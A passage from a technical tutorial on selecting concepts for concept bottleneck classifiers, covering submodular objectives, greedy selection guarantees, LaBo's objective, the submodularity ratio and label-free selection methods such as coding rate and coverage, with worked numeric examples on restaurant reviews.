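An objective F is monotone if adding a concept never lowers it. It is submodular if a concept's marginal gain never grows as the selected set grows. Formally, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any concept j outside T:

F(S ∪ {j}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {j}) − F(T)

Bilmes (2022) explains the idea with drinks in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Coffee and tea are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because either one is enough to wake a person up, while coffee and milk are worth more together than that sum. A submodular objective can represent substitutes like coffee and tea but not complements like coffee and milk. In the running example, "praises the food" (A) and "calls the food delicious" (B) are substitutes, while "lists several faults" (D) and "is long and detailed" (E) are complements.

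### The greedy guarantee

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with k concepts. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) lists the conditions for this guarantee: F is monotone and submodular, and its value for the empty set is 0.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let S* be the best set of k concepts, OPT its value, Sᵢ the greedy set after i steps, and g the gain from the next concept that greedy selection adds. Then

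OPT ≤ F(Sᵢ ∪ S*) ≤ F(Sᵢ) + kg

The first inequality holds because F is monotone. The second holds because S* adds at most k concepts to Sᵢ and, by submodularity, none of them contributes more than it would if added to Sᵢ alone, which is at most g, the largest gain from adding any single concept at that point. So g is at least 1/k of the remaining gap, OPT − F(Sᵢ), and each step closes at least that share. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

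For small budgets, the same formula gives a slightly better guarantee, 75% for two concepts and 65% for ten. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general, unless P = NP. Typical results are much better than the worst case, and *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) notes that greedy selection sometimes comes close to the optimum in practice. One explanation is curvature, which measures how far F is from a sum of separate values. If F is such a sum, greedy selection finds the best set.

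The guarantee applies to the value of F, not the classifier's accuracy. If F doesn't track accuracy well, a classifier that uses the set with the highest F may still predict badly.

### Lazy evaluation

Plain greedy selection recomputes every candidate's gain in every round. With a submodular objective most of this work is unnecessary, because a gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on the gain now. Lazy greedy selection, which *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) describes, uses this limit:

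1. Compute all gains once, add the best candidate, and sort the others by their gains.
2. Recompute the gain of the candidate at the top of the list.
3. If it is still at least as large as the next gain on the list, add that candidate. Otherwise move it down to its new place. In both cases, return to step 2 until the set has k concepts.

Apart from ties, the result is the same as with plain greedy selection. *Scaling Submodular Optimization Approaches for Control Applications in Networked Systems* (2018) notes that the second-best candidate in one round is very often the best in the next, so a single recomputation may be enough. But the saving varies.

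The shortcut is unsafe if the objective isn't submodular. Suppose forward selection by R² uses it in the running example. After the algorithm selects A, "describes friendly staff" (C) and D, the list still contains the old gains of about 0.005 for B and 0 for E. B's recomputed gain is 0.004, which is still above E's old gain, so the algorithm adds B without recomputing E's gain, which has risen to 0.317. R² ends at 0.375 instead of the 0.688 that adding E would give.

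For very large pools, *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) proposes checking only a random sample of candidates in each round. With 300 candidates and a budget of ten, sampling about 69 per round guarantees at least 53% of the best value on average and takes about 690 evaluations instead of 2,955. This saving rarely matters for 300 concepts, because the objective in this section is quick to evaluate. It is more useful when each evaluation involves training a model or calling a language model.

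### The objective in LaBo

The best-known use of such an objective for concepts is an image classifier called LaBo, from Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller model split the sentences into short phrases. For each class, greedy selection then chose k phrases, 50 by default, from that class's own pool P. The objective for a selected set S is

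F(S) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max sim(p, c)

The first sum runs over the selected concepts c. The second runs over all candidates p in the pool, and the maximum is over the selected concepts. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

D(c) measures discriminativeness. To compute it, LaBo takes the average CLIP similarity between the concept and the training images of each class, then divides these averages by their sum. This gives each of the N classes a share q, and the shares add up to 1. The score is the negative entropy of the shares:

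D(c) = Σ q log q

The score is 0 if one class has the whole share and −log N if all N classes have equal shares. With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, and equal shares give −0.69.

The second term, known as facility location, measures coverage of the pool. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the candidates in the pool are the customers, and each contributes its similarity to the closest selected concept. The formula adds up these similarities over all the candidates, although Yang and colleagues call the term "minimax", which suggests that it measures only the worst-covered candidate. The difference matters because worst-case coverage isn't submodular. If two candidates are equally badly covered, improving one leaves the worst case unchanged, and improving the other afterwards raises it.

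Facility location has diminishing returns because a new concept improves a candidate's coverage only if it is more similar to that candidate than every concept already selected, and only by the difference from the closest one. As the set grows, the similarity to the closest selected concept cannot fall, so the improvement from adding a given concept cannot grow. In the running example, B alone has a coverage of 3.05, because its similarities to the five names, including its own, are 0.95, 1, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30. If A is already selected, B adds only 0.05. The same reasoning applies to coverage of the texts, where a text is covered if at least one selected concept applies to it.

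Each concept adds the same amount to the discriminativeness term regardless of what else is in the set, so this term is submodular, like the coverage term. A sum of the two terms with non-negative weights is therefore also submodular.

### Making the objective monotone

The objective as printed is not necessarily monotone, although Yang and colleagues call it that. D(c) is never positive, so adding a concept lowers F whenever its coverage gain is too small to offset its negative entropy. With their weights, this is usually the case. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, α is 10 million and β is at most 10. If the shares are nearly equal, a new concept lowers the first term by about 23 million, far more than coverage can add. Greedy selection that stops when no addition raises F would select nothing.

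*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee, m(1 − 1/e), where m ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how close an objective is to being monotone. But this result requires an objective that is never negative, so it doesn't apply here.

Adding log N to the score of every concept fixes this. The new score is 0 for a concept with equal shares across classes and log N for one that belongs to a single class. The change adds αk log N to the objective for every set of k concepts, so the best set and each greedy choice stay the same. The guarantee now applies as long as the similarities between concepts are also nonnegative.

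The repair also shows that the 63% figure means little by itself, because adding a larger constant per concept would bring the score of every set of k concepts closer to the best score in percentage terms without changing which concepts are selected.

### From many classes to two

LaBo selects the same number of concepts separately for each class, so the total grows with the number of classes and reaches 50,000 for ImageNet. This approach is a poor fit for a text task with two classes, which needs only one list because one weight per concept serves both classes. Separate lists can also overlap, because each coverage term is computed over only its own pool. For example, "describes friendly staff" might be selected from the pool for good reviews and "describes unfriendly staff" from the pool for bad ones.

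Merging the candidates into one pool with a single budget is simpler. If the result should include both praise and complaints, one can set a quota for each. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* covers such quotas, which lower the guarantee from 63% to 50%.

The entropy score needs replacing as well. With yes/no answers, the natural counterpart of the average similarity is the share of texts in each class that get a yes. But the entropy depends only on the ratio of these shares, not on how common the concept is. Suppose 60% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones praise the food, while 2% of bad reviews and 0.1% of good ones mention an insect in the food. With log 2 added, the scores are 0.13 for praise and 0.50 for insects. If the classes are equally large, the correlations with the label are 0.41 and −0.09. The entropy thus ranks a concept that rarely applies above one that is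 informative about many reviews. Embedding similarities cause a different problem because they can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative share is undefined.

A concept's absolute correlation with the label is never negative, so the objective is monotone without modification. This correlation also works for star ratings, which have no separate classes.

### The running example

Let the objective be w times the sum of the absolute correlations, plus coverage of the five names. A enters first at any positive weight, with a correlation of 0.50 and a coverage of 3.05. The table shows what each remaining candidate would then add:

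| Candidate | Absolute correlation | Coverage gain after A | Total gain, w = 1 | Total gain, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B "calls the food delicious" | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 4.85 |
| C "describes friendly staff" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.50 |
| D "lists several faults" | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 3.20 |
| E "is long and detailed" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, greedy selection picks A and D, which have an R² of 0.308. With ten times the weight on discriminativeness, it picks the near-duplicates A and B, with an R² of 0.255. The choice changes where the gains of D and B are equal:

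0.24w + 0.80 = 0.48w + 0.05, so w = 3.125

At both weights in the table, greedy selection finds the pair with the highest F of all ten, so the differences in R² come entirely from the objective. Greedy selection doesn't choose A and C at any weight, although they have a slightly higher R² than A and D (0.313), because either B or D always ranks above C. It also never chooses D and E, which have the highest R² of any pair (0.375) but rank last among the ten on both terms.

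If deduplication has already removed B, a large weight does no harm. The next pick after A is then D, or C if w exceeds 5.

### Tuning the weight

A good weight for one pool may be wrong for another, because the coverage term is a sum over all candidates. If the pool doubles, coverage gains roughly double, while the correlations stay the same. Dividing coverage by the number of candidates removes this effect, but a good weight still depends on the range of similarities the embedding model produces.

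LaBo's α of 10 million is an example of such a scale effect. CLIP similarities differ little between classes. If the shares typically deviate from equality by 1%, the repaired score is about 0.00005, which becomes 500 after multiplying by α. We therefore can't tell from the raw weights which term has more influence.

In practice, one can choose the weight by running the selection with several values, fitting a classifier to each resulting set, and comparing the classifiers on held-out texts. A coarse grid is usually enough, since many weights give the same set. In the example, every positive weight gives one of two pairs.

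Yang and colleagues tuned the weights in this way for 11 datasets and six amounts of training data. In 11 of the 66 cases, including all six for ImageNet, the best coverage weight was 0, so concepts were ranked by discriminativeness alone. Coverage therefore does not always help, and the grid of candidate coverage weights should include 0.

### Coverage depends on the quality of the pool

The coverage term rewards a concept for representing other candidates, even if those candidates don't help predict the rating. Suppose the pool also contains five phrasings of "mentions the parking", with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to everything else, and no correlation with the rating. With w = 1, a parking concept is selected first because it covers the other four, so it scores 6.10 against 5.05 for A. A is selected second, and R² is 0.250.

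No weight restores the selection of A and D. The result is A and a parking concept up to w = 6.35, and A and B above that. Paraphrases act like extra votes for their subject, so this kind of objective needs a deduplicated pool even more than L1 does. When the pool has only one parking phrase, greedy selection at w = 1 picks A and D again.

Deduplication doesn't remove irrelevant candidates that differ from one another. In *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) found many of these in LaBo's pool for pictures of skin lesions. GPT-3 had written phrases such as "may not become apparent for years", which no picture can show. They added a third term to the objective, computed without labels, that rewards concepts whose CLIP scores vary a lot between images. With one labeled image per class, accuracy rose from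 36.5% to 53.2%, but with the full training set it rose only from 80.8% to 81.0%. The size of the improvement with few labels is uncertain because those results are noisy (LaBo itself was less accurate with eight labeled images per class, at 43.0%, than with two, at 44.9%).

For text, the equivalent is the standard deviation of a concept's scores over unlabeled texts. Like the filter for concepts that are almost never or almost always true, it would demote concepts that don't apply to the texts, but it wouldn't demote the parking phrases if many reviews mention parking.

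Another remedy is to multiply each candidate's contribution to coverage by its own absolute correlation with the label. The coverage term remains monotone and submodular, and irrelevant candidates contribute almost nothing. In the example, this weighted coverage alone selects A and D, with or without the five parking phrases. It requires labels and scores for every candidate in the pool, at least on a sample of texts.

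### Other ways to reward diversity

Facility location compares the selected concepts with the pool. Two common alternatives compare them only with each other.

The first subtracts the similarity of every selected pair:

F(S) = w Σ |r| − Σ sim(c, c′)

Here r is a concept's correlation with the label, and the second sum runs over all pairs in S. This objective is submodular if no similarity is negative, because the total penalty for adding a concept then grows with the set. It isn't monotone, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. The balance also shifts during selection, since the objective subtracts one similarity for the second concept and nine for the tenth. The minimum redundancy and maximum relevance rule, which Hanchuan Peng and colleagues published in 2005, subtracts the average similarity instead.

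The second alternative uses the determinant of the concepts' similarity matrix. For two concepts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated concepts and 0 for identical ones. For more concepts, it is the squared volume that their embeddings span. Multiplying the determinant by the concepts' squared correlations with the label balances coverage and discriminativeness. The logarithm of this product is submodular but not monotone. Some methods without labels use a related quantity called the coding rate.

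A determinant can account for redundancy that isn't visible in any single pair of concepts. In the earlier example of complaints about slow service and rude service, the scores of the compound "slow or rude service" correlate at 0.67 with those of each simple concept. A pairwise penalty only adds up these two moderate similarities. The determinant falls from 0.56 for the compound and one simple concept to 0.11 for all three, because the two simple concepts together almost determine the compound.

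The table compares the three approaches for a budget of two, with w = 1 in the first two rows:

| Diversity term | Selected pair | R² | With five parking phrases in the pool | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | A, D | 0.308 | parking, A | 0.250 |
| Pairwise penalty | A, D | 0.308 | A, D | 0.308 |
| Determinant | A, C | 0.313 | A, C | 0.313 |

Irrelevant paraphrases don't affect the alternatives here because neither term depends on the unselected candidates. However, the pairwise penalty favors odd concepts. If "mentions a dog" had a correlation of 0.05 with the rating and a similarity of 0.05 to every other concept, it would be selected after A and before D. Facility location is less prone to this in a large pool, where an odd phrase represents only itself and a common theme represents many candidates.

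Facility location scores a concept well if it is close to many candidates. It doesn't directly penalize selecting similar concepts, although Wang and Paschke include it in their software as "orthogonality selection". The selected concepts end up far apart only because a second concept from the same group would add little to the score.

All three approaches can also use the correlation between scores instead of the similarity between names, but they would then penalize the useful overlap between D and E, as CT-CBM's grouping does.

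### Why R² is not submodular

R² is the obvious objective that accounts for the label when measuring overlap. It is monotone, but suppressors such as E make it non-submodular.

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how serious the violation is. Their submodularity ratio compares what several concepts add one at a time with what they add together. If L is the set already selected and T is a group of at most k further concepts, the ratio for this pair of sets is

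Σ [F(L ∪ {j}) − F(L)] / [F(L ∪ T) − F(L)]

where the sum runs over the concepts j in T. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value for any such T and any L within a given set, here the one that the greedy method selects. It is at least 1 in every case if F is submodular. An earlier result of theirs shows that R² is submodular when there are no suppressors, even conditional ones.

In the running example, if L is empty and T contains D and E, then D and E add 0.058 and 0 separately but 0.375 together, so γ is at most 0.154. Das and Kempe prove that forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R². This guarantee is the usual 63% when γ = 1, but only 14% when γ = 0.154.

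They also give a lower bound for γ, the smallest eigenvalue of the concepts' correlation matrix, which is 0.08 here. This bound is often much too low because it ignores the label. A and B are substitutes, and their separate gains add up to nearly twice their joint gain, yet the smallest eigenvalue for A and B alone is 0.10, almost as low as the 0.08 for D and E. A pool full of paraphrases therefore has a tiny smallest eigenvalue but isn't necessarily difficult for forward selection.

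Das and Kempe prove similar limits for orthogonal matching pursuit and for ranking concepts one at a time. For a budget of two, the guarantees and the real results in the example are:

| Method | Guaranteed share of the best R² | Value here | Share actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 1 − e^(−γ) | 14% | 83% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1 − e^(−γ × smallest eigenvalue) | 1% | 83% |
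| Ranking by correlation | γ / largest eigenvalue of any two concepts | 8% | 68% |

The guarantees are so far below the actual results that ranking the methods by them gives the wrong order. Forward selection does worst with a budget of three, reaching 59% of the best R², but it finds the best set of four. In experiments on two real datasets and one synthetic dataset, Das and Kempe also found that greedy methods often did very well on strongly correlated columns. The submodularity ratio predicted the methods' performance better than the eigenvalues did.

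Evidence on text comes from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026), which used nine rubrics of 4 to 14 criteria each and calculated how much information sets of criteria provide about the labels. The submodularity ratio was between 0.13 and 0.41, so the criteria complement each other about as strongly as D and E do, or somewhat less. The paper reports a spectral version of the ratio. If that is an eigenvalue bound like Das and Kempe's, the true ratios may be higher.

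They got the opposite result when they assembled prompts from short instructions. No combination they tested improved the score by more than the sum of its instructions' individual gains, and on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, that sum was 2 to 9 times the joint gain. Monotonicity failed there, since removing 3% of the selected instructions raised the score. Concepts in a classifier are more like the rubric criteria, so it is safer to expect some complements among them.

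One can often get a more useful limit after the selection has finished, from the gains that remain:

best possible value ≤ F(S) + (sum of the k largest remaining gains) / γ

This also requires a monotone objective. Michel Minoux published the γ = 1 case in 1978. The HotpotQA prompt scored 0.700, and the limit was 0.710 with γ = 1 and 0.740 with γ = 0.25. These limits strictly apply only to an idealized version of the score, because removing an instruction sometimes helped.

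For A and C in the running example, the remaining gains are 0.058 for D and 0.004 for B, so the limit is 0.313 + 0.062/0.154, or 0.72. This is loose, since the best pair has a value of 0.375. But the general guarantee of 14% is useless here, because it allows values up to 2.2 and the value can't exceed 1.

The exact value of γ is hard to find because it depends on the worst combination of concepts, and a pool of 300 has far too many combinations to check. As Spangher and colleagues point out, a random sample can miss the worst combination. The estimate of γ is then too high and the limit too low. For example, a random sample of 400 pairs would have less than a 1% chance of including a particular pair, such as D and E.

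## Selecting without labels

Without its discriminativeness term, an objective like LaBo's measures only coverage, which can be computed without labels. Some tasks have to be done this way. For example, an analyst who wants to know what 10,000 complaints are about has texts but no classes, and a lawyer drawing up a checklist for a report may have no graded reports to learn from.

In other cases labels exist but are a poor basis for selection. With five labeled texts per class, a concept's correlation with the label is mostly noise. The same concepts may also have to serve several prediction tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Ranking by correlation also puts candidates that restate the labels first, whereas a rule that ignores the labels does not specifically favor them.

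*AnyBottle* uses "annotation-free" to mean only that nobody has to mark which concepts apply to which inputs. The method still uses class labels.

A selection rule that doesn't use labels needs something else for the concepts to represent. This can be the texts, the space the embeddings occupy, or a list of requirements.

### Covering each text about once

Picking the concepts with the highest scores works for small sets but can leave many inputs with none of the chosen concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compared the concepts with the highest average activation to random sets on pictures of birds. The top-ranked concepts were 27.7 points more accurate with 50 concepts and 23.8 points more accurate with 100. With larger sets, random concepts did as well or slightly better, and more images showed at least one of the chosen concepts.

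Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, look for a set in which each text fits about one concept. The user states a goal, such as sorting comments on summaries by what is wrong with the summary. A language model reads samples of the texts and proposes 30 to 50 concepts that suit the goal. Another model answers yes or no for every text and concept. If mₓ is the number of selected concepts that apply to text x, the cost of that text is

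- 1 if mₓ = 0
- 0 if mₓ = 1
- λ(mₓ − 1) if mₓ > 1

Here λ is the price of overlap, which was 0.5 in most of their experiments. The next table applies this to six invented reviews:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "talks about the food" | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "talks about the service" | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "gives a lot of detail" | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
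| "describes a restaurant visit" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With a budget of two concepts, food and service cover every review exactly once, for a penalty of 0. Food and "describes a restaurant visit" cover three reviews twice, for a penalty of 1.5. Food and detail miss review 6 and cover two reviews twice, for a penalty of 2.

Greedy selection by coverage would start with "describes a restaurant visit", which applies to every review and is therefore uninformative. No other concept can then add coverage. If a filter has already removed it, greedy selection starts with detail and leaves one review uncovered whichever concept it adds next. With λ = 0, "describes a restaurant visit" and any partner would tie with food and service at an objective value of 0, so the overlap penalty is needed to rule that concept out.

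An integer linear program finds the cheapest set. Let sⱼ be 1 if concept j is selected and 0 otherwise, so that mₓ is the sum of sⱼ over the concepts that apply to text x. Each text also gets an auxiliary variable aₓ:

minimize Σ aₓ subject to aₓ ≥ 1 − mₓ, aₓ ≥ λ(mₓ − 1) and Σ sⱼ = k

The solver lowers each aₓ until it equals the cost of text x. The problem is NP-hard in general, but standard solvers work well on pools of this size. Choosing 8 concepts from 50 gives only about 537 million possible sets.

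Wang, Shang and Zhong tested the selection step on texts with known classes, which the selection didn't see. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes:

| Selection | AG News | DBpedia | New York Times, topics | New York Times, locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program with overlap price | 87 | 71 | 70 | 76 |
| Integer program, λ = 0 | 74 | 71 | 57 | 72 |
| Greedy coverage | 70 | 65 | 55 | 68 |

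On AG News, exact search accounts for 4 of the 17 points between the top and bottom rows, and the overlap penalty accounts for the other 13. The split is similar on the *New York Times* topics. On DBpedia, the whole gain comes from exact search.

These tests suit the method because each text belongs to exactly one class. A review, however, can praise the food and complain about the service, so it does not hurt a classifier if two of its concepts apply to the same text. For a concept bottleneck model, it makes more sense to keep λ small, just large enough to exclude concepts that apply to nearly every text.

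Full coverage is also hard to reach with few concepts. On 12 collections without known classes, eight concepts covered 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts fit exactly one concept. Wang, Shang and Zhong argue that leaving a text uncovered may be better than forcing it into a group it doesn't fit.

The program can also add a fixed penalty for each concept instead of using a budget. With a penalty equal to ten missed texts, it kept 8 concepts on DBpedia instead of 14. The selected concept that best matched each class then applied to 59% of that class's texts on average, compared with 62%.

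### Covering the embedding space

Covering texts requires an answer for every text and candidate. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, select from the wording alone, which is much cheaper. Their method, Auto-Rubric, collects criteria that help a language model judge which of two answers is better. For each pair of answers with a known preference, a language model writes criteria and checks whether a judge who follows them picks the preferred answer. If not, it revises them, up to ten times. Labels therefore shape the pool, but the selection ignores them and greedily maximizes the coding rate:

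C(S) = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|S|) )

Each column of E is the embedding of one selected criterion. If the embeddings have unit length, EᵀE is the matrix of their cosine similarities. I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of selected criteria. C estimates how much information it takes to store the embeddings within an error tolerance ε, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5.

Like the determinant objective described earlier, the coding rate is higher when the selected embeddings span a larger volume. A near-duplicate adds little volume because its embedding points in almost the same direction as that of a criterion already selected. Adding the identity matrix keeps the determinant from being zero when two embeddings are identical.

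For the running example, the similarities between names and natural logarithms give these values:

| Step | Concept added | Coding rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "praises the food" | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| 2 | D "lists several faults" | 1.078 | 0.273 |
| 3 | E "is long and detailed" | 1.220 | 0.141 |
| 4 | C "describes friendly staff" | 1.303 | 0.083 |
| 5 | B "calls the food delicious" | 1.289 | −0.013 |

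The last gain is negative because of the division by |S|. Every new criterion reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, and B adds too little volume to make up for that. If the divisor were fixed, no gain could be negative, and the search would need another stopping rule.

In the example, each concept on its own has a coding rate of 0.805, so the rule's first choice, A, is arbitrary. The rule also can't distinguish between the six pairs that tie for the highest rate, although their R² ranges from 0.090 for C and E to 0.308 for A and D.

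Xie and colleagues add criteria from batches of ten preference pairs and stop after two batches in a row with too little gain in coding rate. They reached that point after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which a language model then grouped under five headings. They conclude that a small set of principles governs human preferences. Part of that result comes from the coding rate formula. With ε = 0.5 and embeddings of length 1, the coding rate can't exceed 2, and 60 unrelated criteria would already reach 1.94. The gain turns negative only if a new criterion overlaps with earlier ones, but the overlap needed shrinks as the set grows. The second criterion has zero gain only if it exactly copies the first. After 59 unrelated criteria, the next one has zero gain if its similarity to just one of them is 0.73.

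The division also removes the guarantee for greedy selection. In *SCORE*, a study on selecting training images, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that the coding rate is submodular when the scale factor is fixed. If a set contains two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one lowers the coding rate by 0.025, and then adding a copy of the other raises it by 0.025. Without the first copy, adding the second would also have lowered the rate by 0.025, so the second copy's gain grew with the set, which submodularity rules out.

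In the ablation, a language model (Qwen3-32B) judged answers with different sets of criteria on two benchmarks:

| Criteria | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Random selection from the pool | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Coding rate | 82.27% | 88.11% |

About half of the improvement over no criteria comes from using any criteria, and the other half from selecting them by coding rate. The gain over random selection is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the full method (standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.22 points).

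But random selection is a weak baseline. Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses k-means clusters, reached 82.57% and 87.37% with the same judge, so it was slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. It also generates its principles differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

### Rebuilding the data from the concepts

The coding rate spreads the concepts out without checking whether any text lies near them. Reconstruction takes the data into account. PCBM-ReD, the image system in *Concepts from Representations*, looks for the concepts whose embeddings best rebuild the embeddings of the images:

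minimize over S: Σᵢ min ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼcⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i, cⱼ is the embedding of concept j in S, and the inner minimum runs over the weights βᵢⱼ. The algorithm is forward selection with the image embeddings in place of the label. At each step, it adds the concept that reduces the total error most.

Suppose text embeddings had only two coordinates, one for food and one for service, and three reviews lay at (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1). With no concepts selected, the error is the sum of their squared lengths, 20. "Talks about the food", at (1, 0), reduces the error to 2. "Talks about the service", at (0, 1), reduces it to 18, and the compound "talks about food and service", halfway between them, reduces it to 7. Food is therefore selected first. Adding either of the other two then brings the error to 0, because subtracting food from the compound gives service. Reconstruction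 error therefore gives no reason to choose the clean service concept over the compound.

PCBM-ReD saves computation by inverting one matrix per round instead of one per candidate. It also drops any candidate that is an exact linear combination of the concepts already selected. Near-duplicates pass that check, although they usually reduce the error very little. In the first round, the printed pseudocode picks the concept with the largest error, apparently by mistake.

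This selection method was more accurate on average than random selection or k-means across three image datasets, especially with few concepts. Accuracy nearly leveled off at 300 concepts. Over 11 datasets, the full system averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 85.72% for LaBo and 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings. LaBo uses a different pool, so its lower accuracy may have little to do with how it selects concepts.

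PCBM-ReD isn't fully independent of the task either. Before selection, a language model rates each concept from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the task, and only those rated above 6 stay. To explain a single image, the system shows only the top three concepts, but its standard setting uses at least 650 to rebuild each image.

For text, *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) uses a simpler measure of how well a concept fits the data. It takes the dot product of the concept's embedding with each text's embedding and computes the variance across the texts. A concept with high variance separates the texts from one another. The search starts at the top of Wikipedia's category graph and moves to subcategories that have more variance than their parent, until it has 100 concepts. The score doesn't penalize overlap, so if two sibling categories have nearly the same meaning, the search can select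 both.

They then passed a language model's internal vectors through these 100 concepts and retrained its later layers. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Concepts chosen from | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts (original model) | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| General text | 91.78% | 90.44% | 98.39% |
| Texts from the task | 91.86% | 90.84% | 98.32% |

Concepts chosen from general text did almost as well as task-specific ones, which is encouraging for sets meant to serve several tasks. But this is weak evidence for the selection rule, because the original vectors have only 384 dimensions, so 100 directions may preserve most of what matters regardless of their names.

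Reconstruction and variance can also both favor concepts that capture differences in length, style or subject, which may have nothing to do with the label. In restaurant reviews, for example, "is long and detailed" could easily be among the first concepts selected.

### Covering requirements

A checklist for judging a document should contain every requirement an expert would check. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured how many of these requirements a language model proposes and how many remain after selection without labels. The tasks come from legal due diligence, the checks lawyers make before a company buys another company or signs a major contract. For each task, experts had written 58 to 73 criteria, such as whether the summary states the total contract value of $43.2 million.

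The language model received only the instructions and 5 to 17 source documents. It proposed criteria freely and also went through the contract provisions, the names that appear in several documents, and the stated facts. A further step added missing figures and references. After deduplication, the pools held 336 to 478 candidates and matched 87.6% of the expert criteria. During development, each new way of searching the documents raised this share by 6 to 10 points, while generating more candidates in the same ways added at most 1.5 points.

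To select from the pool, Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked candidates by recurrence. A candidate's score is its average cosine similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool. The idea is that a requirement the model keeps proposing is probably important. They compared this ranking with a greedy choice that could see the expert criteria and always added the candidate matching the most criteria not yet covered:

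| Candidates kept | Recurrence | Greedy, with expert criteria visible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% | 36.8 |
| 20 | 14.4% | 66.2% | 51.8 |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 52.7 |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% | 34.5 |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% | 15.4 |

With 60 candidates, the greedy choice recovered every expert criterion in the pool, and recurrence recovered well under half of them. Across the four tasks, recurrence recovered 31.5% to 37.3% of all expert criteria, and the greedy choice recovered 86.3% to 89.7%. Generation had missed 12.4% of the expert criteria, so most of the criteria that recurrence missed at this budget were lost in selection.

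Recurrence does so badly because it rewards duplicates. In the earlier pool, the five phrasings of "mentions the parking" have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to everything else. Each phrasing scores (4 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.78, while A and B score 0.47 and the other concepts score less. With a budget of five, the ranking selects all five parking phrases. Facility location also favors this group, but once it has selected one parking phrase, the others add almost nothing. Deduplication doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases below the similarity threshold stay in the pool and still raise each other's scores.

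The recurrence score carries some information about individual candidates. It ranked a candidate that matched an expert criterion above one that didn't about 66% of the time. Discarding the 30% of candidates with the lowest scores raised the pool's F1 score against the expert criteria by 0.066. Recurrence is therefore more useful as a mild filter than as a ranking.

Karkehabadi and colleagues had a language model keep one candidate from each cluster of near-duplicates. This lowered F1 by 0.098 because it removed useful but rare criteria. Having the model judge candidates one by one lowered F1 by the same amount.

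The study doesn't report results for a random selection, which would show how much the ranking helps. A rough calculation suggests that the ranking may help very little. The average pool has 390 candidates. If each expert criterion that the pool covers had three matching candidates, 60 candidates chosen at random would recover about 35% of the expert criteria, the same as recurrence.

The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. There were only four held-out tasks, all from one field. The same language model wrote the candidates and judged whether they matched the expert criteria, and no person checked its judgments. The expert lists aren't the only reasonable ones, so an unmatched candidate may still be worth keeping.

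No deployable rule could make the greedy choice, because that choice requires the list that the system is supposed to produce. Better selection could gain at most 52.7 points at that budget, and a realistic rule would gain only part of that. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest trying facility location and learned measures of novelty on the same pools, but they haven't tested either.

*Rubricon* (2026) looks for missing requirements without an expert list. It generates several complete checklists and keeps the one whose criteria best separate strong answers from weak ones. It then adds criteria from the rejected checklists if they cover something new, and checks the result against the task's explicit requirements. It also has a language model write deliberately bad answers, and adds new criteria for any defects that the checklist does not cover.

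## Deciding how many concepts to keep

Most selection rules let the user decide how many concepts to keep. A sensible limit depends on whether people will read the full list or only the concepts needed for a single text, because a classifier with 100 concepts may need only three for any one text.

### Three ways to count

To understand the whole classifier, a person has to read every concept in it. To understand how it recognizes one class, they need to read only the concepts with a nonzero weight for that class. A customer who asks why the system rejected a complaint needs only the concepts that mattered to that decision.

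For the count per class, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, a study on images, proposed the number of effective concepts, or NEC. With C classes it is

NEC = (number of nonzero weights) / C

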